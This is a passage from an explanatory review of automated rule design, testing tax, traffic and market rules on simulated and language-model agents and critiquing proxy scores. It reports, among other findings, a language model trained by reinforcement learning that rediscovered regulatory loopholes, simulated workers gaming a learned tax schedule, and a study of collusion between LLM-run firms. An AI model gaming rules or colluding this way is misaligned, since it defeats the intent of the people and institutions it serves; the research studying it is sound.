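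Each row of the table has more equality and less fairness than the row below, so the scores alone don't determine which is best. Multi-objective algorithms handle this by returning a range of candidates, none of which another candidate beats on every value, and people then choose among them. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) applied several such algorithms to two toy tax societies, one with two values and one with five, in which agents could differ in the values they held. The solution depended partly on the algorithm.

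### When the score is a poor stand-in for the value

In the run that Montes and Sierra plot for the equality rules, most of the evaders end up as the richest agents. This barely affects the equality score, because ten evaders among 200 agents are too few to change the Gini index much. If the 190 law-abiding agents all had the same wealth and each evader had 50% more, the Gini index would be 0.023, which gives an alignment of 0.95, the same as the published result.

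The fairness score is also flawed, because it measures only where the evaders end up. The algorithm's search therefore did not penalise rules that left law-abiding agents poor as well, and few people would call the resulting society fair. The poorest group always has 40 members, of whom at most ten can be evaders. Even a perfect score therefore leaves at least 30 law-abiding agents in that group, where the fairness rules give them 2 per cent of the fund between them, a tenth of an equal share.

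Both scores are measurable proxies for something people care about. A search makes their flaws more dangerous, as it does with a flawed behaviour model, because the winner among thousands of rule sets may score well because of those flaws.

Montes and Sierra reply that the designer is responsible for deciding what a value means in each setting. The designer can use the Shapley values and compatibility scores to notice an unacceptable result, revise the rules or the scoring functions, and search again until both look right. This is a reasonable division of labour, but the compatibility table can only show the neglect of values that somebody has coded. It shows the problem with the equality rules because fairness happened to be the other value. It doesn't show the 30 law-abiding agents at the bottom. The designer would have to notice them in the plots or the tax rates, and could then add a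 score for the wealth of the poorest law-abiding agent. The designer could also change the fairness score to measure whether evaders end up richer than they would have been by paying, which is closer to what most people object to about tax evasion.

### Stating the link between rules and values in advance

A designer can also skip the simulation and state directly how much each rule supports each value. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) starts from a list of candidate rules and a ranking of values. The designer scores each rule's support for each value from −1 to 1 and states which rules conflict, which are interchangeable and which are special cases of others. A standard optimisation program then picks the combination with the most support for the highest-ranked values, without exceeding a budget or including rules that conflict or overlap.

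The example is border control at an airport. One rule lets all passengers cross freely, and scores 1 for free movement and −1 for safety. The alternatives require passengers to register a passport or fill in a form, and score −1 for free movement and 1 for safety. The society prefers free movement. If the weights are, say, 2 for free movement and 1 for safety, free crossing scores 2 − 1 = 1 and every other rule scores −2 + 1 = −1, so the best choice is free crossing alone. The published answer instead combines free crossing with a form for either locals or visitors, which follows only if the program ignores the negative scores. The combination is also odd, because free crossing lets everyone through without any further step. The program accepts it because the designer listed free crossing as incompatible with a form for all passengers, but not with a form for some of them.

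The method doesn't predict behaviour, so it is fast and avoids errors from a bad behaviour model. Serramia and colleagues typically solved problems with 1,000 candidate rules in about seven seconds and problems with 5,000 in under four minutes. But the method assumes that the support for a rule set is the sum of the support for its rules. In the tax society, a fine is worthless without detection, and adding a rule sometimes lowers the score. Scoring each rule separately can't capture these effects. The method can help a parliament sort thousands of proposals by its stated principles, but it can't predict the effects of adopting them.

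### Searching for rules for language-model agents

Recent projects have applied automated search to societies of language-model agents, and some still search for tax rules. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model proposes tax rates for brackets based on those of the US federal income tax, and revises them after simulated workers have had a "tax year" to adapt. *TaxAgent* (2025) also uses a language model as the tax planner, and reports more equality without much loss of productivity.

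Others search for rules in plain English. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, placed six language-model agents on a grid of 36 squares, in two teams that had to gather materials and deliver them to a building project. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminated the agent that had delivered least. The agents could also attack and rob each other. A constitution is a list of written rules in order of priority, which the agents read in their instructions. Its score is

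S = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

with a minimum of 0. The overseer always leaves at most two survivors, so the highest possible score is 0.6.

The search resembles the genetic algorithm above, except that a language model makes the changes. The model reads a constitution and its results, then writes an improved version. Three populations, each with ten constitutions, developed in parallel for 30 iterations and exchanged their best members every five iterations. When Kumar and colleagues used a single population, one of three runs got stuck on rules under which agents sent messages almost constantly.

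The evolved constitution averaged 0.556, compared with 0.332 for one that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a single attempt and 0.249 for one that instructed agents to be helpful, harmless and honest. The top evolved rule is that agents must immediately deliver any material they are carrying. Agents under the "helpful, harmless and honest" rules spent 62 per cent of their actions on communicating or sharing, compared with less than 1 per cent under the evolved rules. They often announced a delivery when they could have been making it.

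The comparison with Claude is less fair than it looks. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print describes the game without giving the score, while the search received the score after every attempt. They also tested each candidate only twice during the search, compared with the 500 runs in the tax society, because runs with language models are slow and cost money. With so few runs, the winning score is partly luck, and the evolved constitution's score fell from 0.577 in the search to 0.556 over ten runs.

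The proxy problem also appears in the rules. One requires agents to attack only if attacked, on the grounds that "minimizing conflict protects score". Another requires each agent to deliver more than its lowest teammate to avoid elimination. This can change who is eliminated but not how many, since the overseer removes an agent every time.

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared evolved constitutions with rules that the agents proposed and voted on during the run, and with no constitution at all. They added a market in which agents trade goods, and a public goods game, in which each agent receives ten tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool and divides it equally. Each condition had ten runs:

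| Setting | No constitution | Agents' own rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, pool × 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |

The evolved rules did best on the grid and in the public goods game, while the differences in trading were too small to mean much. The comparison somewhat favoured the evolved rules, because Niranjani and colleagues chose the evolved constitution with the highest average over the same ten random seeds they used to compare it with the others. The name "Stability Score" is also misleading, since the evolved rules earned 0.458 on the grid even though no agent survived any of the runs. Each run lasted 80 turns, which was long enough for the overseer to eliminate all six agents.

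In the public goods game, the evolved rules tell every agent to contribute all ten tokens and to spend one token punishing anyone who contributed less, which takes three tokens from the offender. With six players, an agent gains 7.5 tokens by keeping its ten while the others contribute, but loses 15 if the other five all punish it, so the punishment outweighs the gain. The agents that wrote their own rules did not propose punishing each other this way in any of 30 runs. They adopted penalties in 29 runs but left enforcement to the simulation, which could not carry it out.

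Niranjani and colleagues then changed the multiplier and kept the evolved rules as they were:

| Pool multiplied by | No constitution | Agents' own rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

When the multiplier is 0.75, each token in the pool loses a quarter of its value, and agents would do best to keep all their tokens. The evolved rules still make them contribute, and fall from best to worst. The threat of punishment makes it harder for agents to stop contributing, because keeping the tokens now gains an agent 8.75, which is still less than the 15 it could lose.

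The evolved rules' score stays at about 0.47 when the multiplier drops from 1.5 to 0.75, even though the drop cuts what an agent earns under full contribution from 15 tokens a round to 7.5. Productivity in this game is the agents' wealth divided by what full contribution would have earned them, so the score barely changes when both fall by half. A host that watched only this score would not notice that its agents had become half as rich. To see the fall, it would have to compare the rules with another set under the same conditions or count the agents' tokens.

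## Rules tested on agents that learn and adapt

Real taxpayers would respond to a change in the rules, unlike the agents in the 200-agent tax society, so the rules that work best in that society may work badly for real taxpayers.

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) criticised the practice of estimating people's behaviour from past data and then simulating new policies as if that behaviour would stay the same. People choose what is best for them given the policy they expect, so if the policy changes, their best choices change too, and a model fitted to the old choices no longer describes their behaviour. A model can therefore forecast next quarter very well and still be useless for comparing policies.

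One of Lucas's examples concerns inflation. Sellers see the price in their own market but not the general price level. When prices rise faster than they expected, they partly mistake this for stronger demand for their own goods, and produce more. In simplified form:

output = normal output + *k* × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose that *k* is 0.5 and everyone expects inflation of 2 per cent. In a year with 5 per cent inflation, output is 1.5 per cent above normal. If a government sees such years and holds inflation at 5 per cent to raise output permanently, output returns to normal once sellers expect 5 per cent, because the term in brackets is then zero. Even *k* depends on policy, because sellers respond less to price rises when the general price level is volatile.

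The host of the booking platform could make the same mistake. Its logs may show that hardly any users have a second account, but a second account is useless under the current rules and would become useful under a cap of two bookings.

Lucas concluded that an analyst has to model how behaviour depends on the rule, and that this is feasible only for rules people know and understand. An analyst can let software agents learn afresh under each rule set and then observe how they behave.

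### Traffic rules that spread by imitation

Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, let simulated cars try out traffic rules and keep the ones that serve them well. The cars start with no rules. When two of them collide, the system looks back one step, records what each car saw and did, and treats the situation as a game. It then writes every possible combination of prohibitions. For a car on the left and a car on the right that meet at a junction, there are four norms:

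| Norm | Who must stop |
|---|---|
| Never give way | Neither car |
| Give way to the right | The car on the left |
| Give way to the left | The car on the right |
| Always give way | Both cars |

The system gives each norm to a quarter of the cars. Each car then receives a reward of 0 if it collides, 0.7 if it stops safely and 1 if it drives on safely. Morales and colleagues call the result a norms game. It consists of the situation, the norms that apply to it, a record of past rewards, and the expected payoff of each combination of norms. The system estimates these payoffs from the record, giving recent rewards more weight.

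The fitness of a norm is the average payoff to a car that follows it, across both positions and all the norms that the other car might follow. Norms with above-average fitness spread:

new share = old share + old share × (fitness − average fitness)

Suppose half the cars never give way and half give way to the right. A car that never gives way gets 1 only if it is on the right and the other car stops for it, which happens in one encounter out of four, so its fitness is 0.25. A car that gives way to the right gets 0.7 whenever it is on the left. On the right, it gets 1 if the other car stops and 0 if it doesn't. Its fitness is (0.7 + 0.7 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.6. The average is 0.425, so the share of cars that give way to the right rises from 50 to about 59 per cent. Morales and colleagues interpret this as imitation of successful neighbours.

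Anyone reusing the formula printed in the paper will need to correct an error in it. The formula also multiplies each payoff by the share of cars that already follow the norm, which favours common norms. This makes no difference when half the cars follow each norm. But if 90 per cent of the cars never give way, the printed formula gives that norm a fitness of 0.09 and the safer one 0.08, so the norm that causes the crashes would spread. The true averages, 0.05 and 0.40, favour the safer norm. Morales and colleagues report that a single cautious car can be enough for a better norm to take over, so their program probably used the true average.

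A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, a car that switches to another norm does worse. If switching makes no difference, the norm is still stable if it does better against the new norm than the new norm does against itself. "Give way to the right" is stable. When everyone follows it, a car on the left that drives on gets 0 instead of 0.7, and a car on the right that stops gets 0.7 instead of 1. "Never give way" is not stable, because any car that stops gets 0.7 while the rest crash. An evolutionarily stable rule set has one stable norm for every situation, which all agents have adopted.

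Morales and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of two crossing roads on a grid of 7 by 7 squares. The system updated the norms after each round of 200 time steps and stopped when nothing had changed for 30 rounds. This took 54 rounds on average, and the system identified 64 different situations:

- In 12, one car should stop for the other. The cars settled on giving way to the right 49 per cent of the time and to the left 51 per cent.
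- In 7, both cars should stop, for instance because a wreck blocks the road. They always learned to do so.
- In 5, a car is stuck in a jam. It always learned to wait.
- In 40, a car follows another that might brake. Here the paper contradicts itself. The text reports that cars learned to keep their distance 90 per cent of the time, while a table has 10 per cent. A later passage supports the text.

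In the last group, some cars risked a crash because driving on earns a higher average reward than stopping when the chance of a collision is below 30 per cent.

The results also depended on how much the cars minded stopping:

| Reward for stopping safely | Collisions avoided |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | Up to 80% |
| 0.7 or 0.8 | Up to 93% |
| 1 | All |

In the last row, when two cars meet, both give way and stay stopped forever. An analyst who scored rule sets only by collisions avoided would rank this gridlock first, so testing rules on learning agents doesn't make up for a bad evaluation criterion.

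To test stability, Morales and colleagues started 100 further simulations with every car following one of the evolved rule sets. In each of 400 rounds, they added cars that followed random alternative rules. The evolved rules sometimes became less common for a few rounds but prevailed in all 100 simulations.

The method can predict whether agents will accept a rule, but it can't make them accept one that goes against their interests. Cars in a hurry never adopt careful rules, no matter how many other cars they hit. Morales and colleagues planned to add sanctions for such cases.

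### Workers and a tax planner that learn together

In *The AI Economist* (2021), Zheng, Trott and colleagues let the rule-maker learn as well as the agents, an idea they had introduced in a 2020 paper of the same name. Four or ten simulated workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade and build houses. A house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Workers are rewarded for coins and penalised for labour. A run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the rule-maker, called the planner, sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year, the workers share the revenue equally.

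The workers and the planner all use reinforcement learning, which means that they try actions and become more likely to repeat those that bring a high reward. There are two nested loops:

1. In the inner loop, each worker changes its behaviour to increase its own utility under the current taxes.
2. In the outer loop, the planner changes the taxes to increase a welfare score that depends on how the workers respond.

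The behaviour model is the inner loop and the search for rules is the outer loop, and each can easily disrupt the other. Workers who have adapted to a tax of 20 per cent have to learn again when it rises to 50, and until they have done so, the planner has no useful evidence about the higher rate. Zheng and colleagues therefore first trained the workers without taxes. They also phased in the cost of labour, because beginners who faced the full cost could learn to do nothing. They then introduced largely random taxes, at first no higher than 10 per cent, so that the workers learned to respond to many rates. The planner began to optimise only after that. The stage with taxes took a billion steps.

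The main welfare score is equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 − *N*/(*N* − 1) × Gini for *N* workers, which is 1 if all have the same and 0 if one has everything. For four workers, the product simplifies to

0 × richest + 2/3 × second + 4/3 × third + 2 × poorest,

where each word stands for that worker's coins. An extra coin for the richest worker therefore adds nothing unless the tax system passes it on. The score also ignores labour, so it rises if the poorest workers earn more by exhausting themselves. Zheng and colleagues also trained planners on a second score, the workers' utility weighted towards those with low incomes, which does count labour.

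### The comparison with a standard tax formula

The main rival was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez:

tax rate = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*)

*G* is the weight that the planner gives to people above a certain income, relative to the average, and *a* measures how quickly high incomes become rare. The elasticity *e* is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by 1 per cent. If *G* is 0.4 and *a* is 2, the best rate is 26 per cent with an elasticity of 0.87 and 9 per cent with an elasticity of 3.

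Zheng and colleagues first tested a simple economy in which each of 100 workers chooses its hours once, without affecting anyone else. Saez's formula is optimal there, and the planner learned almost the same rates. In the house-building economy, the planner did better than the formula:

| Welfare score | Gain with 4 workers | Gain with 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Equality × productivity | 12% | 8.6% |
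| Weighted utility | 8% | 2% |

For the comparison, Zheng and colleagues tried many values of the elasticity in the formula and used the one that gave the highest welfare, about 3. This favored the formula, because estimating the elasticity in the usual way, from runs with flat taxes, gave 0.87.

They attribute much of the difference between the two numbers to trade. When the tax on the second-highest bracket rises, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the two least skilled workers earn less, even though their incomes never reach that bracket. Saez's formula assumes that one person's response does not affect anyone else.

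The ranking of the other tax systems depended on which score was used. Saez's formula always scored higher than a version of the US federal income tax on weighted utility, but often lower on equality times productivity.

With four workers, the learned taxes were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side. Zheng and colleagues could not explain the learned schedules intuitively. This matters because Lucas argued that people's responses to a rule are predictable only if they understand it. The planner's rule is a neural network that can set new rates every year. The simulated workers had a billion steps to get used to it, far more than a real community would have.

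### Tax gaming that nobody programmed

High earners in the simulation learned to earn a lot in some years and little in others. Suppose the tax is 50 per cent on the first 160 coins and 10 per cent on anything above that. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 80 + 80 = 160. A worker who earns 320 in one year and nothing in the other pays 80 + 16 = 96.

If rates rise with income instead, the steady worker pays 32 in total and the other worker pays 96. This explains why Zheng and colleagues did not see the trick under the US schedule, which has rising rates.

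A simulation with fixed behaviour would have missed the workers' tax gaming. The planner's gains over Saez's formula are also more credible because they remain after the workers have gamed the taxes. An analyst who finds such a trick can change the rule, for instance by taxing average income over several years, and retrain the workers.

But workers can discover only what the simulation allows. Here, a worker's income is the change in its coins over the year, so workers cannot hide income. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of the tax systems depends on which welfare score is used and on there being no behaviour outside the modelled actions.

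Zheng and colleagues write that their method does not suffer from the Lucas critique, because the workers adapt to the policy. This is true of the choices the workers can make, but their skills and tastes are fixed, so a high tax on builders cannot lead anyone to train for another trade. All the workers also share one neural network, which makes them more alike than the agents on a real platform would be. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), describes itself as a proof of concept and does not endorse its learned policies for real use.

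### Language models as taxpayers

Researchers have since replaced the trained workers with language models. *Shachi* (2025) describes an early example from 2024, EconAgent, in which language-model agents work and consume in an economy based on that of Zheng and colleagues.

*LLM Economist* uses the small model Llama 3.1 8B to simulate 100 workers with different personas. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. The workers and the planner adapt without any training, because their prompts list what they tried before and how well it worked. In some runs, workers dissatisfied with their taxes lose utility, so the planner has to consider their attitudes as well as their incomes.

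The workers needed about 120 steps to settle after a tax change. When the planner changed the taxes every 8 steps, it reached only 62 per cent of the best known welfare, compared with 90 per cent when it changed them every 128 steps. A host that tests a new rule too briefly will likewise measure how agents behave while they are still adjusting, rather than after they have settled.

With the seven US tax brackets, the planner's taxes gave 93 per cent more welfare than the actual US rates. As a stand-in for Saez's formula, the researchers then searched for better taxes close to the planner's, and found some that gave 114 per cent more welfare than the US rates. The formula also did better than the planner in a simpler case with three brackets. The abstract nevertheless presents the planner as an improvement on Saez. These gains are not comparable with those of Zheng and colleagues, because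 the welfare score and the baseline are different.

The researchers also let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting for each other, and the third ended up with about 25 per cent less utility.

*TaxAgent* simulates 50 language-model households over ten years and also scores taxes by equality times productivity. Its language-model planner scored higher than the US taxes and Saez's formula after about 40 months. Having no taxes scored worst and led to low productivity, whereas in the house-building economy it always led to the highest productivity. The two papers define productivity slightly differently, and their simulated economies also work differently. In the house-building economy, taxes make work less rewarding. In *TaxAgent*, wages and prices also depend on household spending, and unemployment exceeded 10 per cent without taxes. Whether taxes harm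 productivity therefore depends on how the researchers built the economy, even when the agents can adapt.

It is also unclear how well language models stand in for people. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) notes that most such simulations are not calibrated against observed behaviour, and *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) adds that their outputs vary at random and are hard to validate. A host that governs AI agents has an advantage because it can test its rules on the models its users run. A small model that imitates American taxpayers is a poor substitute for either those models or real people.

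### How far to trust the result of training

Repeated training runs can produce different behavior. The simulated cars learned to give way to the left about as often as to the right, which is harmless as long as they all do the same. In other settings, one outcome may be much worse than another. Zheng and colleagues repeated their main experiments ten times from different random starts and reported the averages. A host will get only one outcome, so it should look at the worst run as well as the average. It can also keep the final rules unchanged and train new agents under them from scratch. If the new agents behave differently, the original score depended on the training history as well as the rules.

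How agents learn also affects how many loopholes they find. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated regulatory settings. For 32 of them, they took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then trained a language model by reinforcement learning to score well under the rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. The trained model rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes that the amendments had closed, compared with 43 per cent when the same model received repeated prompts but no training. Tests with agents that adapt only through their prompts, as in *LLM Economist*, may therefore miss loopholes that trained agents would find.

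The model may already have read about some of the historical loopholes, so the 61 per cent could overstate how well it would do with a new rule. Each time Liu and colleagues patched the rules, further training led the model towards subtler loopholes. A host that repairs its rules after a test should therefore train the agents again under the repaired rules, and should expect to make more than one repair.

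## Five trading rules with the same language-model traders

A host can put trained language models into a small test market, change the rules and see what happens, without training new agents for every candidate rule set. In *Artificial Institutions*, Maxim Chupilkin did this with five ways of organising trade in otherwise identical markets.

### A market with a known best result

Four buyers and four sellers can each trade one unit of a good per period. The buyers value it at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs are 30, 45, 65 and 85. A buyer earns its value minus the price, and a seller earns the price minus its cost. Each agent knows its own value or cost and what happened publicly in earlier periods.

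The price only moves money between buyer and seller, so each trade adds the buyer's value minus the seller's cost to the total gain, or surplus. The largest possible surplus comes from trades between the three buyers with the highest values and the three sellers with the lowest costs: (100 + 90 + 70) − (30 + 45 + 65) = 120. A fourth trade would reduce the surplus by 35. A single price that produces exactly these three trades must lie between 65 and 70, because the third seller drops out below 65 and the third buyer drops out above 70.

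The third trade adds only 5, so a market that completes just the best two still achieves 115, or 96 per cent. A much lower score means the market is losing valuable trades or pairing the wrong traders.

### The five rules

- **Call market:** Everyone submits a sealed price. A program ranks the buyers' bids from the highest down and the sellers' asks from the lowest up, and pairs them in that order. Pairs trade at the midpoint for as long as the bid is at least as high as the ask.
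- **Posted offers:** Each seller names a take-it-or-leave-it price, then all the buyers choose a seller at the same moment.
- **Posted bids:** The buyers name the prices and the sellers choose.
- **Continuous double auction:** Agents arrive in random order, once per period. Each can accept the best offer on the table, leave an offer of its own, or pass.
- **Bilateral bargaining:** The program pairs buyers and sellers at random. Both make one proposal, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

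GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played ten markets of five periods under every rule. All eight traders in a market ran on the same model. A regimented rule stopped them from trading at a loss. The program lowered any bid above the buyer's value and raised any ask below the seller's cost.

| Rule | Share of possible surplus | Trades per period | Buyers' share of the surplus |
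|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | 2.55 | Less than half |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5% | 2.42 | Less than half |
| Posted offers | 66.5% | 1.52 | 83.7% |
| Posted bids | 66.2% | 1.41 | 14.3% |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4% | 1.91 | About half |

If the three best trades took place at a price between 65 and 70, buyers would get 42 to 54 per cent of the surplus. Under both posted-price rules, the side that sets the prices gets far less than this roughly even split would give it. Chupilkin suggests that this side makes generous offers so that someone will accept them. When sellers set the prices, buyers who pick the cheapest seller would add to the effect, since only the lowest prices would lead to trades. A host that looked only at efficiency would think the two rules were interchangeable, although buyers get almost six times as large a share when sellers set the prices as when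 buyers do.

### How each rule loses surplus

The call market works even with a good deal of haggling. If every buyer bids 20 per cent below its value and every seller asks 20 per cent above its cost, the two best pairs still trade. The agents don't have to find a partner or decide when to trade, because the program matches them.

With posted offers, several buyers can choose the same seller, who has only one unit. Only one of them gets it, and the rest go without, even if another seller posted a price they would have accepted. Few periods have no trades, but about half of the three efficient trades don't happen. Letting buyers who missed out choose again would be an easy fix to test.

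The double auction produces almost as many trades as the call market but much less surplus. Agents hold out for better prices more than in the call market, and the order in which they arrive can also pair the wrong traders. Suppose the buyers with values of 100, 90, 70 and 50 buy from the sellers with costs of 85, 65, 45 and 30, in that order. Everybody trades and everybody can gain, but the surplus is 15 + 25 + 25 + 20 = 85, or 71 per cent of the maximum of 120. A host that counted trades would rank this outcome above the best possible one, because the maximum surplus comes from only three trades.

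Random pairing limits the average surplus under bargaining to 101.25, or 84 per cent of the maximum, even if every pair with something to gain trades. The agents achieved about two thirds of that. Each agent makes only one proposal, so a buyer who would pay 90 but bids 50 does not trade with a seller who would take 45 but asks 60. Prices in completed trades were closer to the 65–70 band than under any other rule, so a host that monitored only prices would have picked bargaining, the least efficient rule, as the best.

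### The best rule depends on the model

The averages hide large differences between models (all figures are percentages of the possible surplus):

| Rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Posted offers | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Posted bids | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
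| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

Gemini trades perfectly in the call market. It does worst in the double auction, which ranks second on average. Bargaining is the worst rule for the other three models, but Gemini gets nearly everything there that random pairing allows. Claude Sonnet does best in the double auction, at 81.4 per cent, and worst in bargaining, at 33.2 per cent. It gets 63.8 per cent in the call market, little more than the single best trade would yield.

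The call market scores 17 points higher than the double auction on average, almost entirely because of Gemini. Without Gemini, the two rules score 84.8 and 83.6. A host whose users mostly run Claude Sonnet would do well to choose the double auction, but that rule would work very badly in a market full of Gemini agents. The average over four models doesn't describe either of these markets. It doesn't describe a mixed market either, because Chupilkin never put different models in the same market.

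### How far the numbers carry

Some of the differences between the rules come from the eight values and costs. If every buyer valued the good at 100 and every seller had a cost of 30, all pairings would be equally good, and random pairing would lose nothing. Chupilkin tested only one set of values and costs and lists this among the study's limits.

The runs were also short. Agents that need longer to adjust, as the simulated taxpayers in *LLM Economist* did, might produce a different ranking. Each figure in the table rests on ten independent markets, because periods within a market share a history. Chupilkin counted unreadable answers as passes, so a model that formats its answers badly looks like a reluctant trader. All four models have since been superseded, so the exact percentages are of little use to a host today, but newer test markets show whether the sensitivity to rules remains.

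### Small changes to a rule

Markets called continuous double auctions can work quite differently. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, let 11 buyers and 11 sellers improve their offers repeatedly, for up to 300 turns per round. Averaged over five rounds, the traders achieved 87 per cent of the possible surplus with GPT-5.4 mini, 70 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53 per cent with GPT-5.4.

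The GPT-5.4 agents mostly raised or lowered the best offer by one cent and waited for the gap to close. At that pace, closing a one-dollar gap takes 100 turns, and many rounds ended before the agents had traded. Human traders in Vernon Smith's 1962 experiments, on which the market is based, settled much closer to the competitive price than any of the models. Struski and colleagues did not design the study to measure the effect of model size, and more turns might have helped. Still, if users had upgraded from GPT-5.4 mini to GPT-5.4, the market would have become less efficient with no change in the rules. A host could test a rule that each new offer must improve on the best one by a minimum amount, such as ten cents.

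Agents bargain much better when they can make more than one proposal. In the multi-round bargaining studied in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the weakest group of models achieved 91.0 per cent of the possible surplus and the strongest 98.9 per cent. The low scores in Chupilkin's version are therefore weak evidence about bargaining in general. The stronger models also took more rounds to agree. When delay had a cost, the agents lost about a third of the surplus overall, so a host whose users are in a hurry might still prefer a central program that does the matching.

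Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, also found that central matching generally beat free negotiation in settings such as school admissions. Incentive theory was a less reliable guide to honesty, since top trading cycles, a mechanism under which nobody can gain by lying, did not always produce more honest reports than another mechanism without that guarantee.

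### Showing agents more

The call market looked like the safest choice in Chupilkin's experiment, but its success may depend on what the traders know. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models and changed only an information rule, the type that the Action Situation Language leaves out. In one of their settings, three buyers and three sellers submit sealed prices, and a program pairs them much as in the call market. The agents see either the ranking of everyone's values and costs or the exact figures. For five of the models, the shares of the possible surplus were:

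| Model | Ranking only | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The program still paired traders who could gain from each other. But sellers who knew the exact figures asked for more, and buyers run by most models offered less, so bids were often lower than asks. The loss ranged from under 2 points to 35, depending on the model.

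When two agents swapped goods, exact figures lowered the total gain from 97.7 to 90.8 per cent of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol, but raised it from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, nine of the ten models did better with exact figures, presumably because good swaps were harder to find without them.

The choice of measure can also change which rule looks better. In bargaining with at most four messages, exact figures raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70 to 93 per cent, but the agreements divided the gain less evenly. Erdogan and colleagues score evenness as 4*s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the seller's share of the gain, and this score fell from 0.84 to 0.24. A deal scoring 0.84 splits the gain 70 to 30, and one scoring 0.24 splits it about 94 to 6.

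Too much information can hurt shoppers as well. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a test market built at Microsoft, where agents buy meals or repairs for simulated customers from agents that represent businesses. When the search tool returned 100 results instead of 3, customers' welfare fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The 3-result rule was better with all three models, but the size of the loss from switching to 100 varied about fifteenfold.

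The shopping agents also accepted the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, so a business gained more by answering quickly than by improving its offer. The host could hold the proposals and deliver them together, which would remove the reward for speed.

### Who else is in the market

Batch trading also collects offers and handles them together, clearing all orders at intervals. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with continuous trading in a simulated prediction market. With programmed agents, slow traders lost an average of 3.4 under continuous trading and gained 9.2 under batch trading. Without slow traders, the two rules gave the same results. When Claude models read the news for the agents, batch trading still improved the market's overall score in all six runs but no longer protected the slow traders. A host that had tested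 the rule only on programmed agents would have wrongly expected it to protect slower users.

A mixed market can also move money between users without changing the total surplus. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) kept the rules fixed and varied the model. Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, and the same item fetched $3.64 more on average when Claude Opus 4.5 sold it than when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. The median price was $12. The employees rated deals by the two models as equally fair, so those with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. In a sequel with books, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the agents' negotiating results depended more on the model than on their instructions.

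Complaints are therefore a poor way to discover that a trading rule favours users with better models. Before adopting the rule, a host can check for this by running the test with the mix of models its users have and recording the gains separately for each model.

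## Three ways of forbidding collusion between AI firms

Sellers can obey every trading rule and still harm buyers by colluding, which means limiting competition to raise their joint profits. *Institutional AI*, a January 2026 paper by Marcantonio Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, compares three ways of handling collusion between firms run by language models: no rule, a written ban in the prompt, and a ban that software enforces with monitoring and fines.

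### How two firms can divide a market

The experiment uses Cournot competition, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the total output determines the price. There are two firms and two goods. The price of each good is 100 minus half the number of units the firms produce between them. Firm 1 makes good A for 40 a unit and good B for 50, while Firm 2 has the reverse costs. Neither can make more than 100 units a round.

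For good A, if Firm 2 makes *x* units, Firm 1 earns most by making 60 − *x*/2. If Firm 1 makes *y* units, Firm 2 earns most by making 50 − *y*/2. Both conditions hold when Firm 1 makes about 46.7 units and Firm 2 about 26.7, which gives a price of 63.3. For good B, the firms' roles are swapped, so each firm earns 1,444 a round from the two goods together. This outcome is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, the benchmark for firms that don't collude.

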